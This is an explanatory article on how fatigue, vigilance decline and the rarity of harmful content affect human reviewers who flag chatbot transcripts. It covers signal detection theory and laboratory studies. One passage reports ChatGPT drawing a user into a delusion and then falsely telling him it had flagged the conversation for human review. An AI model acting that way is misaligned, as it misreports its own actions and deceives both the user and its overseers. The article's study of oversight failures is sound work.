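# Reviewer fatigue in the human review of chatbot conversations and its effect on flagging accuracy

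## How people review chatbot conversations and how their errors are counted

Companies that run chatbots store transcripts of the conversations and pay people to read and label some of them. These reviewers may be employees, contractors or crowd workers. A label that marks a harmful or rule-breaking output is called a flag. Companies use the labels to decide whether to close an account or call the police, and to change how the next version of the chatbot answers.

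Reviewers make mistakes, and fatigue is one suspected cause. Fatigue here means a decline in performance, or in willingness to make an effort, that builds up with work and eases with rest. Rested reviewers can make the same mistakes because harmful transcripts are rare, the quota leaves too little time, or the rules are unclear. Researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that tracks flagging accuracy over a shift of reviewing chatbot transcripts. Most of the evidence comes from people who moderate social media, label text, read medical images or screen baggage. How much of it applies to transcript reviewers depends on what they do all day and how their errors are counted.

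### Who reads transcripts, and why

The best-documented review programme concerns the quality of the chatbot's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), an investigation for the news site 404 Media, shows from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. For each item, the contractor summarises what the user wanted, then critiques several versions of the reply and scores them from one to seven (International Business Times Australia, *Inside Project Lily*). OpenAI wants less flattery, fewer emojis and no invented personal experience. The contractors see no usernames, but they may see a summary of the user's earlier chats, which sometimes shows where in the world the person lives (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). Anthropic,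 which makes Claude, confirmed that it also uses human review for users who opt in through a setting, and Google tells Gemini users that people review some saved chats.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses* quotes one Lily reviewer who called the work "very rote" and complained that the guidelines kept changing and often contradicted themselves. The pay was reportedly above $50 an hour. This one person's account is useful evidence about working conditions but weak evidence of how well anyone catches harm, because Project Lily is separate from safety review. According to Tom's Hardware, the raters do not check facts beyond obvious mistakes, and a different operation manually checks for users who might hurt someone. Lily's scores from one to seven also have no misses in the strict sense, since two raters can differ by a point without either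 having overlooked anything.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a safety review process in which automated systems look for signs of trouble in what users write and do, and trained staff then review what the systems flag, along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. An earlier OpenAI blog post, quoted in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI Says It's Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations*, described the reviewers of threats against other people as "a small team trained on our usage policies", with the power to ban accounts.

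These statements are mostly about dangerous users. A chatbot can also give a harmful reply to a user who means no harm, and OpenAI states on a help page that its automatic tools scan the chatbot's replies as well as the prompts. The difference matters less than it might seem for the study of errors, because in both cases a person has to find a few bad transcripts among many and leave the rest unflagged.

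People also label text so that engineers can train and check classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harassment, self-harm or violence. A classifier learns from labelled examples, so a harmful transcript labelled "harmless" teaches it to let similar text through. One such error among thousands of examples does little damage, but if tired reviewers all err in the same direction, the classifier will reproduce their error. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 report under the European Union's Digital Services Act that human raters also periodically review the output of its automatic systems and so find areas where a classifier performs badly.

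These jobs also involve different material. Quality raters read ordinary chats, in which serious harm is presumably rare. Safety reviewers read chats that a filter has already sorted, and engineers who need training data can choose their own mix of harmful and harmless chats. The share of harmful transcripts in a queue or a population is its prevalence, which affects both reviewers' behavior and their scores.

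### The route of one transcript

A user might talk to a chatbot about dieting for sixty messages and, near the end, get advice on hiding an eating disorder from her parents. The company would store the conversation, but probably nobody would read it, since ChatGPT has more than 900 million users.

A conversation can reach a reviewer through a random sample, an automatic filter or a complaint. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching (comparing files with digital fingerprints of known material) among its filters, and says users can also report content. *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, by the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), describes a small test of the complaint route. CCDH researchers posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin, held conversations with ChatGPT about self-harm and eating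 disorders, and reported harmful content through OpenAI's system for EU users. OpenAI responded to one of the 20 reports. The test counted only replies, and reviewers may have read reports without replying.

A chatbot's promise of human review does not send the conversation to a reviewer. Fortune (2025) described a user named Brooks, whom ChatGPT had drawn into a delusion over a very long conversation. When Brooks realised this, ChatGPT repeatedly told him that it had marked the exchange for human review as a serious incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who analysed the transcript, found that ChatGPT had not done so.

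If neither the sample, the filter nor a complaint brings the dieting transcript forward, no reviewer ever sees it, so the miss is not a reviewer's error. Conversations seem to have been missed this way on a large scale in 2025, and better-rested reviewers would not have caught them. A series of updates had made ChatGPT behave like a confidant, and some users lost touch with reality for weeks or months. According to a press article that the AI Incident Database reposted, OpenAI did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place because its investigators were looking for problems such as fraud and foreign influence operations.

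The filter also determines how common harmful content is in the review queue. One measured example involves images rather than transcripts. Business Standard's *OpenAI steps up child safety with new image classifier and ChatGPT warnings* reported that, in early internal tests, OpenAI's new classifier for images of child sexual abuse cut the number of images that needed review by 48% and still found roughly as many abusive ones. The images it selected were about twice as likely to contain abuse. Such a filter would change how much reviewers see and how often they find abuse, even if the reviewers themselves stayed the same.

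If the filter does flag it, the dieting transcript waits in a queue until a reviewer opens it. At OpenAI, the reviewer can find a violation or a risk of violence, send the case up for closer reading, or dismiss it as low risk. Dismissing this transcript would be a miss, and a miss at this stage is usually final too, because nobody outside the company learns of the dismissal and so nobody appeals it. A user whose account OpenAI has closed can generally appeal to a human agent, so false alarms that penalize a user can be corrected. Misses come to light only if a second person rereads dismissed transcripts or if the harm surfaces in some other way, possibly in the news.

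If the reviewer flags the transcript, a serious case goes on to a deeper investigation, and the company reports a few cases to outside organizations. OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for reports of child exploitation, in the first half of 2026 (*Trust & transparency*). It notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to other people. Anthropic has also gone to the police. *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a Florida woman who faces a felony charge after telling Claude about violent ideas.

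A case can still stop at this last stage, after every reviewer has done the job properly. In June 2025 a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence over several days. Automatic systems flagged the conversations and about a dozen employees read them, according to Financial Express' *The chatbot killer*, which relays the Wall Street Journal. Some wanted to tell the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's leaders decided against it and banned the account, because they judged that the case did not meet the standard of a credible and imminent risk. In February 2026 eight people died in a shooting at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and the police named the user as the suspect. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reports allegations that OpenAI's global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police, which OpenAI denies. Whatever the courts find, reviewers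 saw the danger and the case was dropped after their review. It is therefore not a reviewer miss or evidence about fatigue, although it is the best-known failure in the field.

### How a transcript differs from a post or an image

A moderator can take in an image at a glance and most posts in a few seconds, but a chatbot transcript may be as long as a book, or much longer. The Brooks conversation was about a million words long, and a reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need 67 hours to read it once. That is an extreme case, but reviewers start to skim at far shorter lengths.

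Length matters more because the harm is often spread across messages. OpenAI acknowledges that a single message may look harmless while the pattern across a long conversation, or across several conversations, is worrying. In the dieting example, a question about calories is ordinary, and so is a question about what parents tend to notice at dinner. To connect them, the reviewer has to remember the first when reading the second, forty messages later. A reviewer who gets only an excerpt, or who opens the transcript at the message that set off the filter, may be unable to see the pattern.

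Fiction makes conversations harder to review. Mint's *OpenAI ignored employee pleas to report a violent ChatGPT user* describes a Texas teenager who role-played school shootings with ChatGPT in sessions that lasted hours. Role-play about violence is fairly common and legal, but this user had also uploaded a map of his school and photographs of himself with a gun, which change how one reads the rest. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the authorities, and the employees who spoke to the Wall Street Journal knew of no violence by him since.

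Chatbots are also more likely to go wrong in long conversations. Mint's *Think twice before typing!* reported that OpenAI has conceded that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can degrade in long ones. A reviewer who saves effort by reading only the opening of a long transcript therefore skips the part where the chatbot is more likely to fail.

A transcript reviewer can miss harm by never reaching the bad message, by reading it without taking it in, by forgetting what came before it, or by understanding all of it and judging it acceptable. The wrong label is the same in each case, so researchers can't tell from the label alone why the reviewer missed the harm. Baggage screening has a much milder form of this problem.

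### Hits, misses and false alarms

A reviewer who flags a harmful transcript scores a hit. Passing a harmful transcript is a miss, and flagging a harmless one is a false alarm. The hit rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the reviewer flags, the miss rate is the share of harmful transcripts that the reviewer passes, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless transcripts that the reviewer flags. Harmful and harmless transcripts need separate rates because the two groups are so unequal in size.

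Suppose a queue holds 10,000 transcripts, of which 100 are harmful, a prevalence of 1%. At first the reviewers flag 80 of the harmful transcripts and 2% of the 9,900 harmless ones, which makes 198 false alarms. Later their hit rate drops from 80% to 60%, while the false alarm rate stays at 2%. Misses double from 20 to 40, but overall accuracy, the share of all 10,000 labels that are right, only falls from 97.82% to 97.62%. A manager who tracks only overall accuracy would probably not notice the decline. Reviewers who flagged nothing would have an accuracy of 99%, higher than either figure.

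Psychologists deal with this through signal detection theory, which treats each transcript as giving the reviewer some impression of harm, weak or strong. Impressions from harmless transcripts form a bell curve. Impressions from harmful ones form a second bell curve, higher up the scale and overlapping the first. The reviewer flags whatever lies above some cutoff. Two numbers then describe the reviewer. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two peaks, or how well the reviewer tells harmful from harmless. The criterion, c, is the position of the cutoff, measured from the midpoint between the peaks, and a higher c means that the reviewer wants more evidence and flags less. Both follow from the two rates:

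d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve below which a given percentage of the curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the centre. So z(50%) is 0, because half the curve lies below its centre, while z(80%) is about 0.84 and z(2%) is about −2.05. At the start, then, d′ is 0.84 + 2.05, or about 2.9, and c is about 0.61.

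The hit rate can also fall to 60% if reviewers become more reluctant to flag, even though they still tell harmful transcripts from harmless ones as well as before, with d′ at 2.9. Their cutoff for flagging rises, so fewer harmless transcripts clear it too, and false alarms drop to about 0.4%.

| | At the start | Hits fall, false alarms stay at 2% | Hits fall, d′ stays at 2.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hits | 80 | 60 | 60 |
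| Misses | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| False alarms | 198 | 198 | about 41 |
| All flags | 278 | 258 | about 101 |
| Overall accuracy | 97.82% | 97.62% | about 99.2% |
| d′ | 2.90 | 2.31 | 2.90 |
| c | 0.61 | 0.90 | 1.19 |

With d′ unchanged, accuracy goes up while twice as many harmful transcripts slip through. The flags themselves look better too: about 59% of them are correct, against 29% at the start. A supervisor who checks only flagged transcripts would conclude that the team had improved. (When false alarms stay at 2%, c rises a little as well. The cutoff has not moved relative to harmless transcripts, but the harmful curve has slid towards it and taken the midpoint along.)

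The two cases call for different remedies. Reviewers who have only grown reluctant to flag can return to 80 hits and 198 false alarms if the company persuades them to flag more readily. Reviewers whose d′ has dropped to 2.31 can also get back to 80 hits this way, but with about 700 false alarms. They need something that restores their ability to tell which conversations to flag, which might be rest, a better view of the text, or more time.

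The calculation assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which may not be true of real judgements. It also requires a fair number of harmful transcripts, and reviewers see few. If 1% of transcripts are harmful, someone who reads 500 will see about five, so one extra miss lowers the measured hit rate by 20 percentage points. Most importantly, the calculation requires knowing already which transcripts are harmful, and reviewers often disagree about that.

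Published figures rarely allow this calculation. OpenAI used to refer some 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Mint. *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 alone. OpenAI has said that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today, so it has evidently lowered its threshold, a company-wide change of criterion. Better detection or more users may also have raised the number, and separating these causes requires hit rates and false-alarm rates as well as a count of referrals. In its 2024 report to the EU, under a heading about accuracy and possible error, OpenAI gave a 42% improvement for one of its classifiers on an internal test. About its human agents, it wrote only that internal experts regularly review their performance and give them more training where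 they see patterns of inaccuracy.

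## Attention decline and monotony in long sessions

People who watch for something rare tend to notice it less often the longer they watch, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is an obvious possible explanation when a reviewer fails to flag harmful transcripts late in a session, but most experiments on it used clock hands, tones and flashes of light, which are very different from conversations.

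### What counts as a vigilance decrement

*Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) defines vigilance as the ability to monitor one's surroundings and detect rare but critical events, as when driving down a long, empty highway where almost nothing calls for a response. It uses "sustained attention" only for more intense work, such as driving through a city at rush hour. This distinction is useful here, although many psychologists use the two terms interchangeably. A Project Lily contractor, who has to critique and score every reply, works more like the city driver. A safety reviewer who dismisses one harmless conversation after another is closer to the highway driver, although reading takes more effort than watching an empty road.

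A decrement is a decline in performance over time, so a single low score cannot show one. A reviewer who misses a constant 40% of harmful transcripts throughout the day has a high miss rate but no decrement. Sleepiness, boredom and general tiredness often accompany a decrement, but each can occur without one.

Sleepiness is a low level of arousal, the body's general readiness to react. Researchers often measure the effects of lost sleep with the psychomotor vigilance task, in which people press a key as soon as a timer starts running. According to Klein and Feltmate's history of the research, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), these effects show up even in versions of the task that last three minutes. A reviewer who has slept four hours may therefore miss harmful replies from the first transcript on. If she misses as many at the start of the session as at the end, she is sleepy but has no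 decrement. A short sleeper who starts well but declines faster than her colleagues is harder to classify. Lack of sleep makes the decrement worse, so she probably has both problems, and only a comparison with her own well-rested sessions would show how much each contributes.

Boredom is a feeling about the task, and a reviewer who is bored from the first page can still catch every harmful reply for an hour. The Lily reviewer who called the work "very rote", for example, may have flagged conversations with perfect accuracy. Some theories nevertheless treat boredom as the cause of the decline in performance over a session.

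General tiredness is the hardest to separate from a vigilance decrement. Suppose a reviewer spends four minutes on a transcript in the morning and six in the afternoon, but misses nothing. In a laboratory, her slowness would count as a vigilance decrement, since a 1966 review cited by Klein and Feltmate concluded that slower reactions and missed targets reflect the same psychological change. But someone who only has to press a key when a light flashes has no good reason to be slow. A reviewer may be slow because she is rereading, which may keep her from missing anything. If her speed returns after a rest, she was fatigued, but she had no vigilance decrement because her detection never fell.

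### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. According to the US National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, the operators were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but on long flights over the Bay of Biscay they noticed fewer of the blips on their screens as the hours passed.

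Mackworth reproduced the job in a laboratory and published the results in 1948. Shalev describes the apparatus in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white surface, one step every second, and occasionally skipped a step. Participants had to report the skips, which occurred 12 times in 20 minutes, or about once in every hundred movements. Some participants watched for one hour, some for two, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Another group watched for two hours while also waiting for a telephone message, which came after an hour and encouraged them to try harder. A further two-hour group had a second display on which an aircraft supposedly entered a danger zone after an hour, and Mackworth warned them to be on high alert at that point and to expect more skips.

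Participants missed many more skips after the first half-hour and did not recover while they kept watching. The National Academies put the early loss at about 10%, followed by a slower decline over the rest of the two hours. Participants who took the break returned to their initial level of performance, which is why the decline counts as a form of fatigue. The danger zone did not affect performance. Waiting for a telephone message made people worse overall, but they improved sharply when it came.

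Shalev treats the telephone message as motivating. Klein and Feltmate group the call with the break, as an interruption that restores performance, and say that urging people to be attentive had no effect. Because the call both interrupted and encouraged people, the experiment doesn't show which of the two helped. But the failure of the danger zone suggests that just telling reviewers how much a miss matters would not protect them.

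### How large the decline is, and which tasks show it

Later reviews agree that the decline comes early. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, plotted together the results of 37 studies of simple visual signals. When the signal stood still, detection fell quickly but only slightly, and the decline was essentially complete after about 35 minutes. Moving signals, such as Mackworth's pointer, produced larger losses, which Teichner attributed to tired eyes as well as failing attention. The National Academies cite a later estimate by Teichner that at least half of the final loss occurs in the first 15 minutes. Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues (2019), in *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques*, cite a single study in which detection fell 15% over 30 minutes of a monotonous task.

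It is unclear whether these percentages are shares of the starting hit rate or percentage points. For reviewers who begin by flagging 80 of 100 harmful transcripts, a 15% fall would raise the number of misses from 20 to 32 if it is a share of the starting rate, or to 35 if it is in percentage points. Either increase would matter to a company, but nobody has shown that reviewers' hit rates fall this much.

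Teichner sharply criticized the studies he worked with. Most participants got too little practice. Many experimenters had not properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and some participants did far better during the watch than in the pre-test. Averaging results over 10 to 30 minutes hid the steepest part of the decline. The smooth curve is also an average across people, and Hemmerich and colleagues note that individuals rarely follow it, so it would be a poor guide to when any one reviewer's performance starts to decline.

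The decline can come much sooner than Mackworth's half-hour. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a series of images and have to spot the ones that stay on screen longer. Nine in ten images last 800 milliseconds, and the rest last 1,120. People get worse at spotting the longer ones within three minutes.

Attention decline also depends on what people have to compare. In the late 1970s the psychologist Raja Parasuraman distinguished simultaneous tasks, in which everything needed for the judgement is present at once, from successive tasks, in which people compare what they see or hear with a standard held in memory. Detecting a tone inside a burst of noise is a simultaneous task, while noticing that a tone is slightly louder than usual is a successive one. Parasuraman tested both kinds of task at 15 and 30 sounds a minute, in three 15-minute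 blocks. Hits and false alarms fell in all four conditions, but sensitivity (d′) fell only when listeners had to judge loudness from memory at the faster rate.

This neat rule did not last. In 1995 See and colleagues combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992, with 138 experimental conditions, and found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of them. They divided the fall in sensitivity between the first and last periods of each watch by a measure of the random variation in the scores, so that zero means no fall. The average was 0.71. They also separated sensory tasks, such as judging brightness or loudness, from cognitive tasks, which use letters, digits or other symbols. Klein and Feltmate reprint the averages, whose categories cover 136 of the conditions (the number behind each average is in brackets):

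| Kind of task | Fall in sensitivity at a low event rate | Fall in sensitivity at a high event rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sensory, compared with a remembered standard (successive) | 0.38 (15) | 0.72 (45) |
| Sensory, everything present at once (simultaneous) | 0.91 (7) | 0.74 (30) |
| Cognitive, compared with a remembered standard (successive) | 0.78 (3) | 0.76 (5) |
| Cognitive, everything present at once (simultaneous) | 0.00 (1) | 0.47 (30) |

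Transcript review is a cognitive task, and it is successive because the reviewer compares what she reads with rules she remembers and with earlier messages. If each transcript is one event, the event rate is also very low. The average decline for tasks of this kind is large, but it is based on only three conditions. Some of the experiments classed as cognitive also used tasks that required little thought. In one that Klein and Feltmate describe, people looked at a series of blurry digits and responded to the zeros.

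Experiments with more complicated displays also had mixed results. The National Academies describe one in which people watched three displays at once and their performance declined from the first signal. In others, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for hours with little or no decline, although they missed many signals throughout. A company that measured only the change over a session would have wrongly concluded that these people were performing well.

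### Why detection falls

According to theories of mental depletion, watching is hard work because constantly telling signals from non-signals uses up people's limited mental resources faster than they can restore them. If so, harder tasks should produce steeper declines, and people should need rest or easier work to recover. In the experiments Hemmerich and colleagues review, higher demands increased the decline in several cases, and sleep deprivation made it worse.

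Underload theories hold the opposite, that watching gives people too little to do, so they get bored, carry on mechanically and start thinking about other things. If so, an easy, monotonous task should produce the worst decline, and more variety or a second task should help. Some evidence supports this too. In one comparison, people did worse on a less demanding task than on a dual task, and other experimenters improved performance by making the task more varied or engaging. People also report more stray thoughts as a session goes on, which fits underload but does not prove it, since a depleted person's mind might wander too.

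Some researchers try to reconcile these results by proposing that people perform best at a moderate level of demand. One experiment found pronounced declines under low and high mental load but not under moderate load, though this pattern does not always replicate. The idea is also hard to test unless researchers define the moderate level beforehand, because they can otherwise attribute any decline to too much or too little demand.

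On a third account, the watcher's resources stay constant but her priorities change. People unconsciously weigh the benefit of continuing against the benefit of other things they could be doing, and the task seems less worthwhile as time passes and nothing happens. If so, a reward should restore performance without any rest, and an attractive alternative should make it worse. In experiments, rewards during a watch have improved performance, but only briefly. The recovery after Mackworth's telephone message also supports this account, if the encouragement rather than the interruption caused it.

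These recoveries are the best evidence against a simple depletion theory, because people who had run out of resources could not improve without resting. A depletion theorist could reply that people keep a reserve, possibly glycogen, a form of sugar that brain cells would draw on for brief efforts that seem worthwhile. That would explain why rewards help only briefly, but Hemmerich and colleagues consider the role of glucose and glycogen unproven.

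Thomson, Besner and Smilek combined several of these ideas in 2015. They argued that the mind wanders by default and that keeping it on a task takes executive control, the ability to direct one's own attention. In their view, this control weakens over time even though the total supply of resources does not. Later work found that people whose control declined more also had a larger vigilance decrement, but the correlation was small, and another study found no decline in control at all.

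Klein and Feltmate think that each explanation holds some truth and that several causes usually operate together. The theories still make different predictions. If boredom causes the decline in attention, a reviewer should do worst after fifty easy, harmless chats in a row and better after a stretch of dense, ambiguous ones. If depletion causes it, the easy chats should give her some rest and the dense ones should tire her. Giving reviewers easier transcripts as relief would therefore help if they are depleted but do harm if they are bored. If attention instead depends on whether the effort seems worthwhile, a bonus for each harmful transcript found should sharpen it at once, at least for a while.

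Peter Hancock raises a more radical objection, arguing that experimenters create the vigilance decrement by forcing people to keep watch. Hemmerich and colleagues answer that drivers of automated cars and people doing surveillance or military monitoring show the decrement too. Even if Hancock is right, reviewers would still be affected, because someone else decides what they read and when they may stop.

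### Lost sensitivity or growing caution

Ever since researchers first applied signal detection theory to the decrement, they have disagreed about whether watchers lose sensitivity or raise their criterion. In 1963 Broadbent and Gregory concluded that the criterion rose while d′ held steady. In the same year J. F. Mackworth and Taylor, whose participants watched for brief pauses in a moving clock hand, reported a fall in d′. (Broadbent and Gregory's evidence had an odd gap, as Klein and Feltmate point out: hits had not declined in their study.)

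For some time most researchers agreed with Broadbent and Gregory. In a 1977 review, Swets, one of the developers of signal detection theory, found that people almost always became more cautious over a watch and often did not lose sensitivity. When sensitivity (d′) did fall significantly, it fell by about 20%. The 1995 meta-analysis instead suggested that lost sensitivity was common.

Thomson, Besner and Smilek challenged that conclusion in 2016. In many vigilance tasks, people make almost no false alarms. When they grow more cautious about reporting a target, hits fall but false alarms can barely fall further, so calculated sensitivity drops even though actual sensitivity hasn't changed.

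Suppose a person watches for targets among 600 non-targets in each half-hour, and her true d′ stays at 4. At first she detects 80% of targets and should average about half a false alarm per half-hour. Later she becomes more cautious about reporting targets and detects 60%, which lowers the expected number of false alarms to about 0.05. The experimenter will probably count zero false alarms in both half-hours. Because z is not finite at zero, the experimenter has to substitute a small number, such as half a false alarm. With that substitution in both half-hours, measured d′ drops from about 4.0 to 3.4, although her ability to tell targets from non-targets hasn't changed.

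Thomson and colleagues tested the argument by asking participants to respond whenever a word named a four-legged animal. For one group, all the other words named everyday objects, which hardly anyone would mistake for an animal. For the other group, some of the other words were lures that named creatures without four legs, and these were as common as the targets. Sensitivity seemed to fall in both groups when the researchers used all the responses. When they compared only targets with lures, sensitivity no longer fell, though people still grew more cautious.

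In a 2017 reply, Fraulini and colleagues objected to both the theory and the method. Klein and Feltmate partly agree with them, because Thomson and colleagues passed over much of the older research. Some of that research avoids the floor problem. Parasuraman's listeners, for instance, rated their confidence after every sound, which gives a usable measure of sensitivity even when there are few outright false alarms. Their d′ still fell in one of the four conditions. Klein and Feltmate conclude that a measured loss of sensitivity can be an artefact, but that it is wrong to dismiss the loss in every task.

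Recent work adds another possible explanation: lapses, or moments when the person is not taking in the task at all. McCarley and Yamani (2021) compared how people responded to strong and weak signals early and late in a session. Lapses cause people to miss even the strongest signals, which someone who has only become more cautious should still catch. They found lower sensitivity, more caution and more lapses late in the session. When Román-Caballero and colleagues applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found evidence of more lapses but not of lower sensitivity.

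Lapses in attention can look like both lower sensitivity and a stricter criterion. Suppose the reviewers from the earlier example, who flagged 80 of 100 harmful transcripts and 198 of 9,900 harmless ones, now dismiss a quarter of the queue without taking it in but judge the rest as well as before. Hits drop to 60 and false alarms to about 149. Calculated from these totals, d′ falls from 2.90 to 2.42 and the criterion rises from 0.61 to 0.96, so the reviewers seem both less able to recognize harmful transcripts and more reluctant to flag them. Clearer rules or an instruction to flag more readily would not help with the transcripts they never took in.

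Caution can also grow for a reason that has nothing to do with fatigue. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and found that people often begin by responding more often than there are targets, then bring their responses into line with the true number. That is learning, and a rest should not undo it. The full recovery after Mackworth's break suggests that learning was not the whole story there. A new reviewer who flags less in her second week may nonetheless have found out that harm is rarer than she expected, and a day off would not change her mind. (The effect of rarity itself on misses is a separate matter, since it also appears in rested people.)

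The floor problem also applies to reviewers. A false-alarm rate of 2% is easy to measure across 10,000 transcripts, but a reviewer who reads 20 an hour will average fewer than one false alarm an hour. Most of those 20 will also be chats that nobody would flag, like the everyday objects in the word experiment. Harmless but violent fiction is more like the lures, so a change in how well a reviewer tells it from real danger would be a better measure of her sensitivity than her accuracy on chats about recipes.

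### From a clock face to a transcript

Several features of transcript review should protect reviewers from the vigilance decrement. A harmful reply stays on the screen, whereas the skip of Mackworth's pointer was over in a moment. According to the National Academies, signals become easier to detect as they last longer, up to about four seconds. In his 1971 book *Decision and Stress*, Broadbent concluded that detection does not decline at all when the signal does not disappear. If that applied to transcripts without qualification, most of the laboratory evidence would be irrelevant to them.

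At 250 words a minute, a reviewer reads a harmful passage of 15 words in 3.6 seconds. She can reread it for as long as she likes, but she will do so only if something has made her suspicious. If she was skimming or distracted, the passage was as brief for her as a signal in a laboratory attention experiment. The chance to reread therefore gives the least protection when she has noticed nothing odd.

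Hemmerich and colleagues cite evidence that people do better on vigilance tasks when they control how fast the items come. A reviewer who feels her attention slipping can slow down or stop for a minute, which Mackworth's participants could not. But she can also speed up to finish sooner. If people stop making an effort once a task no longer seems worth it, a reviewer who controls the pace may skim rather than have lapses of attention, and she would then have shorter reading times on the conversations where she misses something. A strict quota would make it much harder for her to slow down, while she would still be tempted to hurry.

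The judgement itself also differs. A skipped step can be recognised without context, but whether a reply about calories is harmful depends on who asked and what came before. In a 1981 experiment described by the National Academies, Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until some of the detections had become automatic. Performance on those stayed stable, and declined only on tasks that still took deliberate effort. An experienced reviewer may well spot a slur or an explicit threat automatically, but is unlikely to spot a gradual turn towards self-harm over forty messages that way. The experiment therefore gives some reason to expect accuracy to decline more on long, gradual cases, although its tasks were much simpler than reviewing conversations.

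Unlike laboratory participants, reviewers also know that a miss could hurt someone. Hemmerich and colleagues mention a study in which people reading mammograms, X-ray images of the breast, did not lose sensitivity over time. This task is closer to transcript review than any clock test is, because the reader searches an image that stays in view for a rare and serious target. But the study concerns images, and readers with steady sensitivity could still have grown more cautious about reporting a target. High stakes alone do not prevent a decline, as the wartime radar operators showed.

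Findings about stray thoughts and lapses in attention are the hardest to apply to reviewers, because they come mainly from people waiting for simple signals. Reading supplies new content, which may hold attention better, especially when the conversation is absorbing. But people also sometimes reach the bottom of a page and remember none of it. Studies would have to use transcripts to measure whether reviewers do this more often as a session goes on, and whether harmful passages regain their attention.

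The timing of errors is a partial check on whether the decrement seen in the laboratory also occurs in review work. In the laboratory, most of the loss comes within the first half-hour. If a reviewer stays accurate all morning and begins to miss things at four in the afternoon, general tiredness or the day's workload would be a likelier explanation. Comparing the first and last hours of a shift could also overlook a real decrement, because most of the fall would already have happened during the first hour.

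A reviewer who reads 250 words a minute covers 7,500 words in half an hour, and some conversations are far longer. Her attention could therefore go through the full decline seen in laboratory studies before she reaches the end, where chatbots' safeguards are also more likely to have weakened. If reviewers missed more in the late parts of long transcripts, declining attention could be the reason, but they could also have forgotten the beginning or stopped reading. A researcher could distinguish these explanations by giving some reviewers the late part first, while they are fresh, with a summary of what came before.

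## Why rare harms are missed more often

A well-rested reviewer who has just started work can still miss harmful transcripts because they are rare. In what psychologists call the prevalence effect, people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if each one is just as easy to recognise. Rest should not remove this effect, but raising the proportion of harmful transcripts might. A reviewer who moves from a queue in which 1% of transcripts are harmful to one in which half are should catch a larger share of the harmful ones, even without a break.

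### Rare targets and rested searchers

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had 12 people look for tools in pictures of overlapping, half-transparent objects, a little like X-rays of suitcases. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

In 2007 Wolfe's group moved on to X-ray images of luggage, which are harder to search. WBUR (2011), a Boston public radio station, reported an example that Wolfe uses to explain his laboratory results. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 bags with guns and knives when they are in a stack of 40, but eight or nine when the same 20 bags are in a stack of 1,000.

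That comparison alone doesn't rule out fatigue, because someone who searches 1,000 bags is probably more tired and bored than someone who searches 40. Experiments that mix common and rare targets in one session are better evidence, because, as *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* points out, general inattention should affect both kinds. When Wolfe and colleagues mixed targets, people missed 11% of the common ones, 25% of the rarer ones and 52% of the rarest.

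In an experiment described in *How did I miss that?*, people searched for particular objects and, at the same time, for anything in a certain category. When both kinds of target were equally common, the error rates were 23% for category targets and 9% for particular objects. When category targets were rare, people missed 37.5% of them and 5% of the particular objects.

It matters how rare each kind of target is, as well as how rare targets are overall. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of this gap may be due to unfamiliarity, because players had little chance to learn what the rarest items looked like, but reviewers would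 have the same problem. A filter might raise the prevalence of harm in a queue to 30%, mostly threats and sexual material. A reviewer who caught nearly all of those could still miss the one conversation in which the chatbot explains how to hide an eating disorder.

### Giving up early and wanting more evidence

Wolfe and colleagues first attributed the effect to people ending their searches too soon. Someone who keeps answering "no target", and is nearly always right, speeds up until she gives up on a picture in less time than she normally needs to find a target. Eye movements fit this explanation. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people look at fewer objects in each picture as targets become rarer.

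Speed is only part of the reason people miss rare targets. In 2007, Wolfe's group penalised participants who answered too fast, but they still missed many rare targets. The group concluded that rarity also raises the criterion, so that people want more evidence before they report a suspicious shape, even when they are looking straight at it.

A later experiment, whose abstract Schneier quotes in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, tested the two explanations by putting targets in 98% of simulated bags. People made more false alarms, as one would expect if they had lowered their criterion, but they did not rush their "yes" answers the way people rush "no" answers when targets are rare. Fatigue would not explain this result either, since there is no obvious reason for tired people to favor "no" when targets are rare and "yes" when they are common.

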